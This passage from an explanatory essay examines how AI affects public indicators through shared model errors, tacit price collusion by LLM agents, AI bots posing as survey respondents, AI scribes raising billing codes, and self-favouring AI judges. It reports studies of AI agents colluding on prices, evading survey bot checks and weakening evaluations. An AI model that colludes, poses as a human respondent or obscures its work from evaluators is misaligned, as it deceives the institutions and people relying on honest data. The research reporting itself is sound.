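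σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far off the average will typically be.

| Correlation between clinics' errors (ρ) | Standard error, 500 clinics | Standard error, 5,000 clinics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045σ | 0.014σ |
| 0.01 | 0.11σ | 0.10σ |
| 0.3 | 0.55σ | 0.55σ |

With 500 clinics, a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between their errors makes the standard error of the national average about twelve times as large as when errors are independent. Adding clinics barely helps, because the variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ², where σ is the standard deviation of each clinic's error. If σ is 5 percentage points, the average will typically be off by 0.2 points when errors are independent and 2.7 points when ρ is 0.3. In the second case, the ministry could not tell whether a three-point rise was real.

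Errors like these can push the average either way. For example, an AI model that misreads an ambiguous rule about which patients count might raise or lower every clinic's figure. Gaming only pushes the average up, and averaging over more clinics does not reduce a bias they all share. If every clinic inflates its share by 10 points, the average is 10 points too high whether there are 5 clinics or 5,000.

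The ranking of the clinics would still be correct, because every clinic's score would be inflated by the same 10 points. A bonus for the top 50 clinics would therefore go to the right ones, but a bonus for every clinic above 65 percent would go to many that had not earned it. The minister would also announce an improvement in the nation's blood pressure that had not happened.

### Why everyone might choose the same model

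In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sensible individual choices can lead to a monoculture that leaves everyone worse off. In their mathematical model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

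Under fairly general conditions, two firms can each do better by using the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, even though together they would hire better people if each relied on its own judgement. When both use it, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. If it made its own ranking, it would assess the remaining candidates independently.

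The result proves that this loss can happen, not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither analysis concerns gaming, but clinics face a similar choice. Each will pick the software that most improves its own score, and the resulting loss of comparison falls on the ministry rather than on any clinic.

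Using different software would protect the ministry only if different AI models behaved differently. Researchers have tested whether models give similar answers, whether they make the same mistakes and whether they act together. Two clinics can get similar advice that is correct, or share a mistake that benefits neither. They act together only if each responds to what the other does.

### Similar answers

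*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum of 1, and answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

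*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. But it also found that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Among pairs of answers that expressed quite different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. The original answers passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither study collected people's answers to the same requests. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared models with people in simple coordination games and found that the models' choices were much more alike than people's when nobody had a reason to match.

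People can edit or ignore what a model suggests, so similar suggestions need not lead to similar work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 finished programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of these programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices. Programmers have long used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and the habit spread much faster after ChatGPT appeared. By May 2026, 91.9 percent of the programs that set such a number used 42.

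The programs also became more alike in variable names and other routine code, but their methods for solving the problem stayed as varied as before. Burtch suggests that people still chose the method themselves and left the details to AI, and expects methods to converge too when people care only about the result. A clinic manager who asks AI for a higher score without saying how to get it is leaving the choice of method to the AI.

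Kaggle contests also offer a rough parallel to the gaming of indicators. Contestants can see their scores on a public leaderboard while they work, but the winner is whoever scores best on a private one, which uses data they cannot see. Burtch found that scores dropped more from the public leaderboard to the private one in contests where the programs were more alike. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if contestants were using the same tricks to fit the public data.

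### Shared errors

The variance formula depends on whether models are wrong together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that errors may become more correlated as models improve.

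In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) questioned how much of this agreement should be called monoculture. Some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are more tempting, so even independent models will often make the same mistakes. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank greatly and sometimes became slightly negative.

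If a confusing payment rule leads every model to make the same mistake, a ministry's national figure is wrong even if the models have nothing else in common. But the cause of the mistake affects the remedy, since rewriting the rule would help in this case and switching models would not.

Jo and colleagues also found that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to disappear, because questions that all of those models got wrong looked difficult. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. A ministry whose clinics all exclude the same patients could similarly conclude that those patients are impossible to treat.

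Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation with a formula equivalent to the one above. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6. The comparable figures for people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of items, so human errors were also correlated, but less.

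These correlations come from tests of language, and a clinic's record also contains errors from nurses, equipment and patients. If AI accounts for a quarter of the variance in clinics' errors and the rest is independent, ρ for the clinics' records falls to about 0.1 using Kohli's correlation. The standard error across 500 clinics is 0.32σ, still seven times what it would be if all the errors were independent.

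Buying models from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false claims. In a version of the test that read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and in another version it rose slightly.

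Choosing a more accurate model reduces shared errors more than choosing a different one. If two models each wrongly accept a fraction p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 20 percent, cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this probability from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate to 10 percent, with ρ still at 0.36, lowers it to 4.2 percent.

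Agreement can also be useful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a stock market with AI traders. With accurate information, a larger share of AI traders kept the price closer to the stock's true value. When every trader read the same false commentary, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. If clinics share a model that gives good advice about changing patients' drugs, care could improve across the country within months, but the same model could spread a misleading guide to the payment rules just as widely.

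### Acting together

Sellers can earn more if they all keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's prices but could not exchange messages, and they were instructed only to seek long-run profit. They soon settled on prices above the competitive level.

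Small changes in wording affected the prices agents charged. Agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price, when their instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. An agent charged more when the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into its notes. The main finding also held with GPT-5.2, a much later model.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well collusion among AI agents persists when the sellers differ. They used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and measured how far prices were above the competitive level.

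| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both aiming for long-run profit | 22% |
| Two, one aiming only for short-run profit | 10% |
| Two, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two, one using a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Differences in goals and information lowered the high prices, but a difference in model size did not. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing plans occasionally.

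Agents sometimes coordinate openly when they can communicate. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business.

Clinics have no reason to coordinate if each one's payment depends only on its own score. But if the ministry bases next year's target on this year's average, they would all gain by holding their scores down together. Silent coordination among 500 clinics still seems unlikely, because prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment were close to competitive with just five sellers. It is more plausible where a few large organizations produce the number, as a panel of banks did with LIBOR. For most public indicators, shared advice and shared errors are the greater risk.

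### A shared trace and a single correction

Sceptics can argue that monoculture makes gaming easier to catch, because anyone who identifies a shared trick can recognise it wherever it is used. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a similar point about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that warned about monoculture.) They argue that if every employer uses one algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and eliminate, because outcomes come directly from that algorithm's ranking rather than from the interaction of many algorithms.

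Suppose 400 of the 500 clinics game their scores and the ministry thoroughly inspects 10 clinics chosen at random, about 8 of which will be gaming. If each clinic has invented its own trick, the inspectors find about 8 tricks and the other 392 or so continue. If all 400 got the same trick from the same model, the inspectors are almost certain to find it, and one new rule can stop it at every clinic. Reliance on the same model therefore makes inspections more useful, even though it makes comparisons between clinics less useful.

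The trick may also leave traces that inspectors can search for. Hundreds of clinics might justify exclusions with the same unusual phrase, much as Kaggle programmers all chose 42. The national exclusion rate might also stay near 8 percent for years and then reach 18 percent within two months, which is probably too fast for a change in patients to explain. A clinic can hide the phrase by asking the model to reword it, but a national jump is harder to hide. Both clues are weaker if the same models also write the underlying patient records.

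Once the ministry knows about a trick, it could ask developers to stop their models from recommending it. If three companies supply all 400 clinics, the ministry would have to persuade three companies instead of 400 managers. The companies could release the change within days, whereas the US Department of Labor had to change its rules and wait for more than 600 training centres to adapt. There seems to be no well-documented case of a developer correcting a model to protect a public indicator, so how fast this would work is a guess.

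Having developers correct their models would work best if there are only a few developers, they are willing to act, and a model can recognize the gaming. They may not be willing, because much gaming is legal and the clinics are paying customers. A developer might act quickly on falsified readings but refuse to withhold advice that a lawyer could give. Developers also have no control over copies of an open model that clinics have downloaded and run themselves. Correcting one model would not be enough if others can find the same gaps, as four other open models did in Liu and colleagues' SocioHack experiment.

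Recognizing the gaming may be the hardest part. When a clinic takes a third blood-pressure reading, the model may have no information about whether staff will average all three or keep only the lowest. SocioHack showed that a model is also unlikely to object if a manager asks only for a higher score. Correcting the model comes too late for a clinic that has already learned the trick, since its staff can continue without the model.

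Central control also means that a mistaken update reaches everyone as quickly as a good one. If a developer made its model too cautious about exclusions, clinics across the country might start keeping frail patients on drugs that harm them.

### What kind of diversity helps

*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), a reply to John and colleagues' work on the proxy treadmill, argues that a diverse and changing pool of agents limits the damage when a measure stops tracking its goal. In such a pool, some clinics will not have adopted the latest trick, so a ministry can use their results to see what the others' would look like without it. Hedden and Raghavan reject several other objections to monoculture, but they accept that a varied set of algorithms can gather more information than one algorithm of the same quality.

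The evidence above suggests that using software from different companies is not enough to keep behaviour diverse. Models from different developers share many errors, and a smaller version of the same model still kept prices high. On Kaggle, variety survived where people made the important decisions themselves, and differences in goals and information reduced the high prices. The ministry would probably get a better comparison from a region where doctors decide which patients to exclude than from one where clinics use a rival company's model to decide.

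A ministry can also create variation deliberately. It could choose 50 of the 500 clinics at random, pay them a fixed amount, and compare them with the 450 it pays by results. If σ, which now includes real differences between clinics as well as errors, is 5 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is 5 × √(1/50 + 1/450), or about 0.75 points. Ten points of inflation among the clinics paid by results would be obvious, even if all 450 used the same method.

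The gap would include any real improvement that the payments had caused, so the ministry would still have to check some patients' blood pressure independently. It would also need to know what software the 50 clinics were using. If they used the same software as the paid clinics, and it had learned there to raise scores, it might inflate the comparison group's figures too, and the gap would then understate the gaming.

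## Reach: when AI produces the data behind the indicator

A comparison group protects the ministry only if the clinics' records are roughly accurate. Clinics now use software to write many of those records. AI can therefore distort an indicator before anyone calculates it, whether or not a manager is trying to raise the score.

### From a reading to a national figure

Suppose a patient's systolic pressure is 148, just over the 145 limit. Her reading goes through five steps before it becomes part of the national figure.

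| Step | What AI can do | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Choose which patients to call in and when to suggest a second reading | A nurse from outside the clinic measures the same patients |
| Recording | Listen to the appointment, write the note and enter the reading | The monitor's own memory, or an audio recording |
| Classifying | Suggest diagnosis codes and reasons to exclude her | An outside doctor examines a sample of patients |
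| Adding up | Calculate the clinic's share and submit it | The ministry recalculates the share from individual records |
| Interpreting | Summarise the results of 500 clinics for the minister | Analysts compare the trend with strokes and hospital admissions |

Recording has changed quickly. An ambient scribe is a program that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of the technology in England, explains that these tools can also write letters and fill in the patient's record directly. In one large health system, over 7,000 physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million appointments within 14 months, according to *Beyond human ears*. *AI Scribes in Health Care* describes evaluations that found wrong information, omissions and invented content in the notes, in some cases at high rates.

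A check catches only errors introduced after the data it starts from. If the scribe transcribes 148 as 138, the ministry can recalculate the clinic's share from individual records and get the same wrong answer. A doctor who reviews the notes can find a wrong code but not a wrongly transcribed reading. To test the record itself, someone has to measure the patient again or check the monitor.

When different people wrote the note, chose the code and calculated the share, a false figure usually had to get past several of them. If one supplier's software does all three, an error in the note will carry into the code and the share, and the data will look consistent at every stage up to the ministry.

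### When the reviser cannot see the gaming

Researchers could detect the job-training centres' timing tricks because they had accurate records of when training ended. When the source data is false, institutions lose this kind of evidence and cannot tell whether an indicator needs revising or whether a revision has worked.

Suppose the clinics' recorded share rises from 60 to 70 percent, then falls to 66 percent when the ministry restricts exclusions. Two different histories could have produced these figures.

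| | Real share before the revision | Inflation before | Real share after | Inflation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The revision mostly failed | 60% | 10 points | 60% | 6 points |
| The revision worked | 66% | 4 points | 66% | 0 points |

Patients may be no healthier than at the start, with most of the gaming continuing, or care may have improved and the gaming stopped. More data from the same clinics will not show which is true. If outside nurses measured 1,000 randomly chosen patients and found 61 percent below the limit, with a margin of error of about 3 points, the ministry could rule out the second possibility.

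If nobody detects the problem, revision time has no end, however quickly the ministry could draft a new version.

### AI respondents in online surveys

Many indicators come from surveys about people's work, health or opinions. In an opt-in survey, people sign up to answer questions, usually for a small payment. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether AI could pass as one of these people.

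Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program in two parts. One part reads the survey page, including pictures and video, and enters answers with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The other is a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini, that generates answers for an invented person with a given age, education, income and home state, and stores its earlier answers. The model's instructions were about 500 words long and gave no guidance on particular questions.

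Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a certain answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. In 6,000 attempts at 20 such checks, the program made 10 errors. It never answered that it had done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. Researchers also set tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, and the program declined 97.7 percent of them. To save time, Westwood generated these answers without the part that imitates typing and mouse movements, so the pass rates cover only the program's answers, not its behavior on the page.

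Completing a survey using AI cost about 5 cents, while a typical survey pays the respondent $1.50. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 added answers for the other candidate are enough to reverse it.

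The program also tended to produce the result researchers expected. In a repeat of an experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike, it usually inferred the hypothesis that people are more willing to attack a country that is not a democracy. Its support for a strike was 34 points higher when the country was not a democracy, compared with about 10 points among people in an earlier replication. AI respondents can therefore make a weak effect look strong, whereas careless respondents usually add noise that makes an effect harder to find.

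### How common AI respondents are

Westwood showed that such a program could work, but did not measure how many were in use. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to several AI agents, to respondents on seven platforms and to 211 people in person. The in-person group showed that people often failed some of the tests, which made those tests useless for finding AI. Five tests separated people from AI well, and the table shows how many respondents failed at least one of them.

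| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

The most effective test looked at typing. Many agents typed too fast or too evenly, or used too few keystrokes for the text they produced.

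These figures are not yet estimates of how many respondents were AI. If p is the share of AI agents on a platform, s is the share of agents that fail the tests, and f is the share of people who fail them, then

share failing = ps + (1 − p)f

If 2.4 percent of humans (f) and all AI agents (s) fail the checks, about 3.7 percent of Prolific's respondents were AI. If only half the agents fail, the figure rises to 7.6 percent. Nobody can measure s for agents that go undetected. The estimates could also be too high, because people at home may paste text or look up answers more than people sitting with a researcher, which would raise f.

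Zhang and colleagues tested what better agents could do. Six agents designed by outside experts who had not seen the survey all failed. An agent designed by another expert, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, passed all four of the tests it attempted. But it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1.

In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on these results, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) are not reassured by this protection because AI keeps getting cheaper. The agent would break even in about 2.6 years if the cost of running it halved every year, and in under ten months if the cost fell tenfold every year. They also point out that people running agents can learn from published tests which behaviour to hide. Someone who wants to shift a poll doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, 52 responses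 cost $324, although that person would also need 52 accounts that the polling company happened to select.

Getting and keeping those accounts may be the hard part. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected on a platform that tracks people's devices and behaviour over many surveys. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16 percent of 400 from MTurk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots taking the same survey did better than people, which suggests that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned bots. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result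 and had not let outsiders test its detector.

Both studies found by far the most trouble on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. On other platforms, fully automated respondents seem to be a minority, and a small one on the best platforms. People who use AI for only some of their answers may be more common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss this partial use of AI.

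Surveys that anyone can join through a public link are less protected. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that expected about 60 responses and received 32 in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. The jump made the problem obvious, but 30 false responses spread over a month might have gone unnoticed.

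### What survey organisations have changed

In April 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) proposed changes to its ethics code, partly because of AI. According to its summary (AAPOR, 2026), revisions to the code would no longer have to wait for a review every five years. The following month, AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026) set out a framework for disclosing how a survey used AI. Disclosure helps readers judge honest researchers' work, but it does not stop a respondent from secretly using AI.

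Panel companies also responded. Verasight published *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* in November 2025, the same month as Westwood's paper. NORC's *Fraud problem reshaping survey research* observes that several companies quickly assured customers that their panels were safe, without publishing rigorous evidence. NORC has a commercial interest too, since it runs a competing panel recruited by random sampling. Zhang and colleagues have since supplied some outside evidence, and their results differ widely between companies.

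Better screening is difficult even when the false answers come from people. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on a November 2024 survey of 11,114 people. Trap questions, such as whether someone had visited the International Space Station, flagged 18 percent of respondents and removed most of those who said yes to almost everything. But Westwood's program passed such questions every time.

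Checking identities did worse. Mercer, of the Pew Research Center, kept only respondents whose names and addresses matched a list of registered voters. The share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions rose from 7 to 12 percent. Many honest people had refused to give their details, and some dishonest ones had given details that matched, perhaps someone else's.

Random sampling also protects a survey, because the organisation chooses the respondents. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* compares what a cheat could earn from opt-in surveys and from Pew's own panel. Someone with five fake accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 per survey, could make $30,000 a month. Pew invites people by post, allows each person one account and pays an average of $11 per survey for fewer than two surveys a month, so a cheat would earn at most about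 $22 a month. Panel members can still use AI to answer, but they cannot pose as thousands of respondents.

A British case shows how much a second survey can matter. In April 2025 the Bible Society reported that the share of people in England and Wales who went to church at least monthly had risen from 8 percent in 2018 to 12 percent in 2024. The polling company YouGov had collected the data from its opt-in panel. British Social Attitudes, which chooses households at random from a list of addresses, found no such rise. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that the share of adults who attended a Christian service weekly fell from 8 percent in 2018 to 5 percent in 2024.

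In March 2026 YouGov told the Bible Society that it had not properly applied some of its fraud controls. The society withdrew its church attendance report, about eleven months after publishing it. The case shows that contaminated data can produce a believable social trend. This trend was discredited because other organisations had asked randomly chosen people similar questions. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* does not attribute the false answers to AI, so the case is not evidence of AI fraud.

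### AI notes and medical bills

American insurers usually pay more when a doctor's billing codes describe a sicker patient or a more complex appointment. The industry calls a general rise in those codes an increase in coding intensity. An AI scribe can raise coding intensity by writing down more of what happened, and some companies use this as a selling point. *Policy brief*, a paper on scribes and the "coding arms race", quotes the developer Ambience Healthcare saying its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". Axios reports a case study in which another scribe, Suki, raised monthly revenue by up to $1,000 per provider.

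The evidence that coding intensity has risen is fairly strong. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI-enabled scribing* used national claims data to show that high-level codes became more common at six large hospital systems after they adopted AI scribes. *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), from a working group convened by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, concluded that providers' use of AI was increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending. Axios reports that both insurers and providers in the group agreed that coding intensity had risen.

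Insurers and hospitals, which both have a financial stake in the answer, disagree about why. Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers linked AI-powered coding tools to about $663 million in hospital spending over three years, or roughly $11 for each of the approximately 62 million members covered, according to Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million*. They linked at least another $1.67 billion in outpatient spending to more aggressive coding. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls the accusation of inappropriate coding unsubstantiated and says it ignores other causes of the rise.

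The increase may partly correct an older error. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, suggests in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that doctors used to code appointments too low because their notes were incomplete or they feared breaking the law on false claims.

An invented example shows how both explanations can be true at once. An insurer pays $90 for a moderate appointment and $130 for a complex one. A clinic has 100 appointments, 50 of which are actually complex.

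| How the clinic codes | Coded as complex | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| From the doctor's brief notes | 40 | $10,600 |
| Accurately | 50 | $11,000 |
| From the scribe's notes | 60 | $11,400 |

Half of the $800 increase corrects the old under-coding, and half is inflation. The insurer sees the total rise from $10,600 to $11,400 but not the middle row.

One way to separate the two is to check for the treatment that should accompany a diagnosis. If a hospital records twice as many severe complications but gives no more of the treatment they require, inflation is the more likely explanation. Blue Cross Blue Shield found a similar gap in maternity care, where coding had diverged from clinical practice. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* reports that the gap added about $22 million to spending in 2023 and 2024. This method works less well for routine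 appointments, where a more complex code may not require any particular treatment.

The alternative is to review records one by one, which Digital Health Insights considers necessary for distinguishing real from inflated complexity. But if the scribe wrote the record, the reviewer may only confirm that the software's code matches its own note. A better test would be to give outside coders audio recordings of a random sample of appointments and compare their codes with the clinic's.

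Insurers are already acting without such tests. On October 1, 2025, Cigna began automatically reducing many mid- and high-level claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code. If an insurer reduced every complex claim in the example, it would pay $9,000, which is $2,000 less than accurate coding would cost. Cigna's exception avoids some of that underpayment, but it favours clinics with the fullest notes, which scribes are good at producing. A doctor who codes honestly but writes brief notes could lose money while a clinic with inflated notes does not. Digital Health Insights similarly expects large hospital systems to defend their coding better than small practices can.

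Higher coding can also distort indicators that have nothing to do with billing. Health authorities often compare a hospital's deaths with the number a statistical model predicts from its patients' recorded illnesses. A hospital with 100 deaths and 100 predicted deaths has a ratio of 1. If a scribe makes the same patients look sicker and the model predicts 110 deaths, the ratio falls to 0.91, and the hospital appears safer although just as many people died. The authority could recalibrate the model if every hospital's coding rose equally, but when only some hospitals use scribes, those hospitals keep an advantage even after recalibration.

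### When AI grades work that AI produced

Institutions can also use AI to judge quality directly, for example by marking essays or scoring clinics' letters to patients. This creates a further problem if the AI judge prefers writing like its own.

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared AI judges with people in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own answers a win rate about 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers thought they had too little data to establish a bias. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). When they trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models also favoured those summaries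 more.

A model might favour its own work without recognising it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text the models could easily predict, whoever had written it. A school that used one company's model for marking might therefore favour pupils who wrote with another company's.

Some of this preference is deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. The models were less reliable judges when their own answers were wrong. These four studies used models that are now old, so the size of the bias today is uncertain.

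Even a modest bias could create a false trend. Suppose an AI marker adds 5 points to any essay written with AI, and the share of such essays rises from 20 to 80 percent. The average mark would rise by 3 points without any change in quality, and an education ministry might conclude that its new writing curriculum had worked. The ministry could check the rise by having teachers mark a random sample without knowing who or what wrote each essay. It would also need some pupils to write under supervision to find out whether they had learned to write.

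### Weakening the evaluation itself

Wang and Huang, whose model of measured and unmeasured tasks appeared earlier, name two kinds of gaming after Goodhart and Campbell. In the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays fixed and the agent moves effort towards whatever it covers, as when a clinic neglects depression because the ministry pays for blood pressure. In the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making the evaluation cover less. It can do this without tampering with the evaluator, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess.

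In the Goodhart regime, the ministry can improve matters by measuring more, but in the Campbell regime a capable agent may weaken the new measurements faster than the ministry can add them.

Wang and Huang first assume that the share of an agent's work covered by an evaluation stays the same or shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. It could shrink without any strategy on the agent's part, because more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work. They then suppose that an agent can deliberately divert some of its budget to weakening the evaluation. They conjecture that it will do so only above some threshold of capability, where another hour spent weakening the evaluation starts to benefit the agent more than another hour of production.

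For example, suppose a clinic earns 10√h points from h hours of real care, and one point for every hour spent making its records harder to check. Each hour of care up to the 25th adds more than a point, and each later hour adds less. To maximize its points, a clinic with 20 hours spends all of them on care. If AI gives it the equivalent of 100 hours, it spends 25 on care and 75 on obscuring its records.

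In this example, patients stop benefiting from the clinic's extra capacity but lose no care. Wang and Huang also conjecture a "capability trap", in which a more capable agent leaves the evaluator worse off. That would happen here only if the weaker evaluation led the clinic to shift effort away from care it used to provide.

They call these ideas conjectures because the starting assumption is plausible but open to dispute, and because they have not proved in general that the net benefit of weakening the evaluation crosses zero only once as capability grows. If it crossed several times, there would be no single threshold. Testing these ideas would require agents capable enough to reach the threshold.

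The threshold depends on how much an hour of obscuring records earns, as well as on capability. If that hour earned two points instead of one, the clinic would start obscuring records after about 6 hours of care instead of 25. The police officers in Campbell's examples needed little capability to delay recording complaints, because leaving a form blank was so easy. A clinic whose software already writes every note may be in a similar position. The survey evidence fits the passive part of the theory better than the strategic part, because most people who send an AI agent to answer a survey want the payment and damage the survey without meaning to.

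### What independent checks cost

People falsified records long before AI, and automation can remove some opportunities to do so. If a blood-pressure monitor sends its reading straight to the patient's record, nobody can round 147 down to 140. An accurate AI scribe might also record a high reading that a busy nurse would have left out. Whether AI makes records better or worse depends partly on how accurate they were before, which is often unknown.

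Automated systems also leave logs. Oakes says that scribes provide very reliable timestamps, so an insurer with access to them could quickly find a 12-minute appointment that a clinic had billed as 40 minutes. In Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, she calls for AI-driven billing to be easier to audit. But the clinic or its supplier usually holds the logs, and privacy rules may limit what an insurer can see. Timestamps also don't show whether the diagnosis was right.

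The ministry can also go back to the patients to check the data. If it costs $100 to send a nurse to measure one person's blood pressure, the total cost depends on what the ministry wants to know.

| What the ministry checks | Visits | Cost | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The national share | 1,000 | $100,000 | 3 points |
| Every clinic's share | 50,000 | $5 million | 10 points per clinic |
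| 25 clinics chosen at random | 2,500 | $250,000 | 10 points per clinic |

A national audit is cheap and would expose a false national trend, but it would reveal very little about which clinics deserve a bonus. Checking every clinic costs 50 times as much and still misses modestly inflated figures. Auditing 25 random clinics a year is affordable, but gives each clinic only a one-in-20 chance of being audited. If gaming earns a clinic $6,000 a year, the penalty would have to exceed $120,000 to make it unprofitable, even if every audit caught it. The ministry must also choose the patients to check from a source the clinics don't control, such as pharmacy records, because a clinic's own list will leave out anyone it has excluded.

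Surveys with random samples cost more than opt-in surveys, and they depend on people agreeing to take part. Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended its main survey-based employment estimates in October 2023 after the response rate fell below 20 percent. Requiring respondents to prove they are human could lead more people to refuse. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect identity checks to rely increasingly on cameras and other physical signals, and warn that undocumented workers and political minorities are among the people most likely to refuse. Their refusals could make a survey unrepresentative of the population even if it excluded AI responses.

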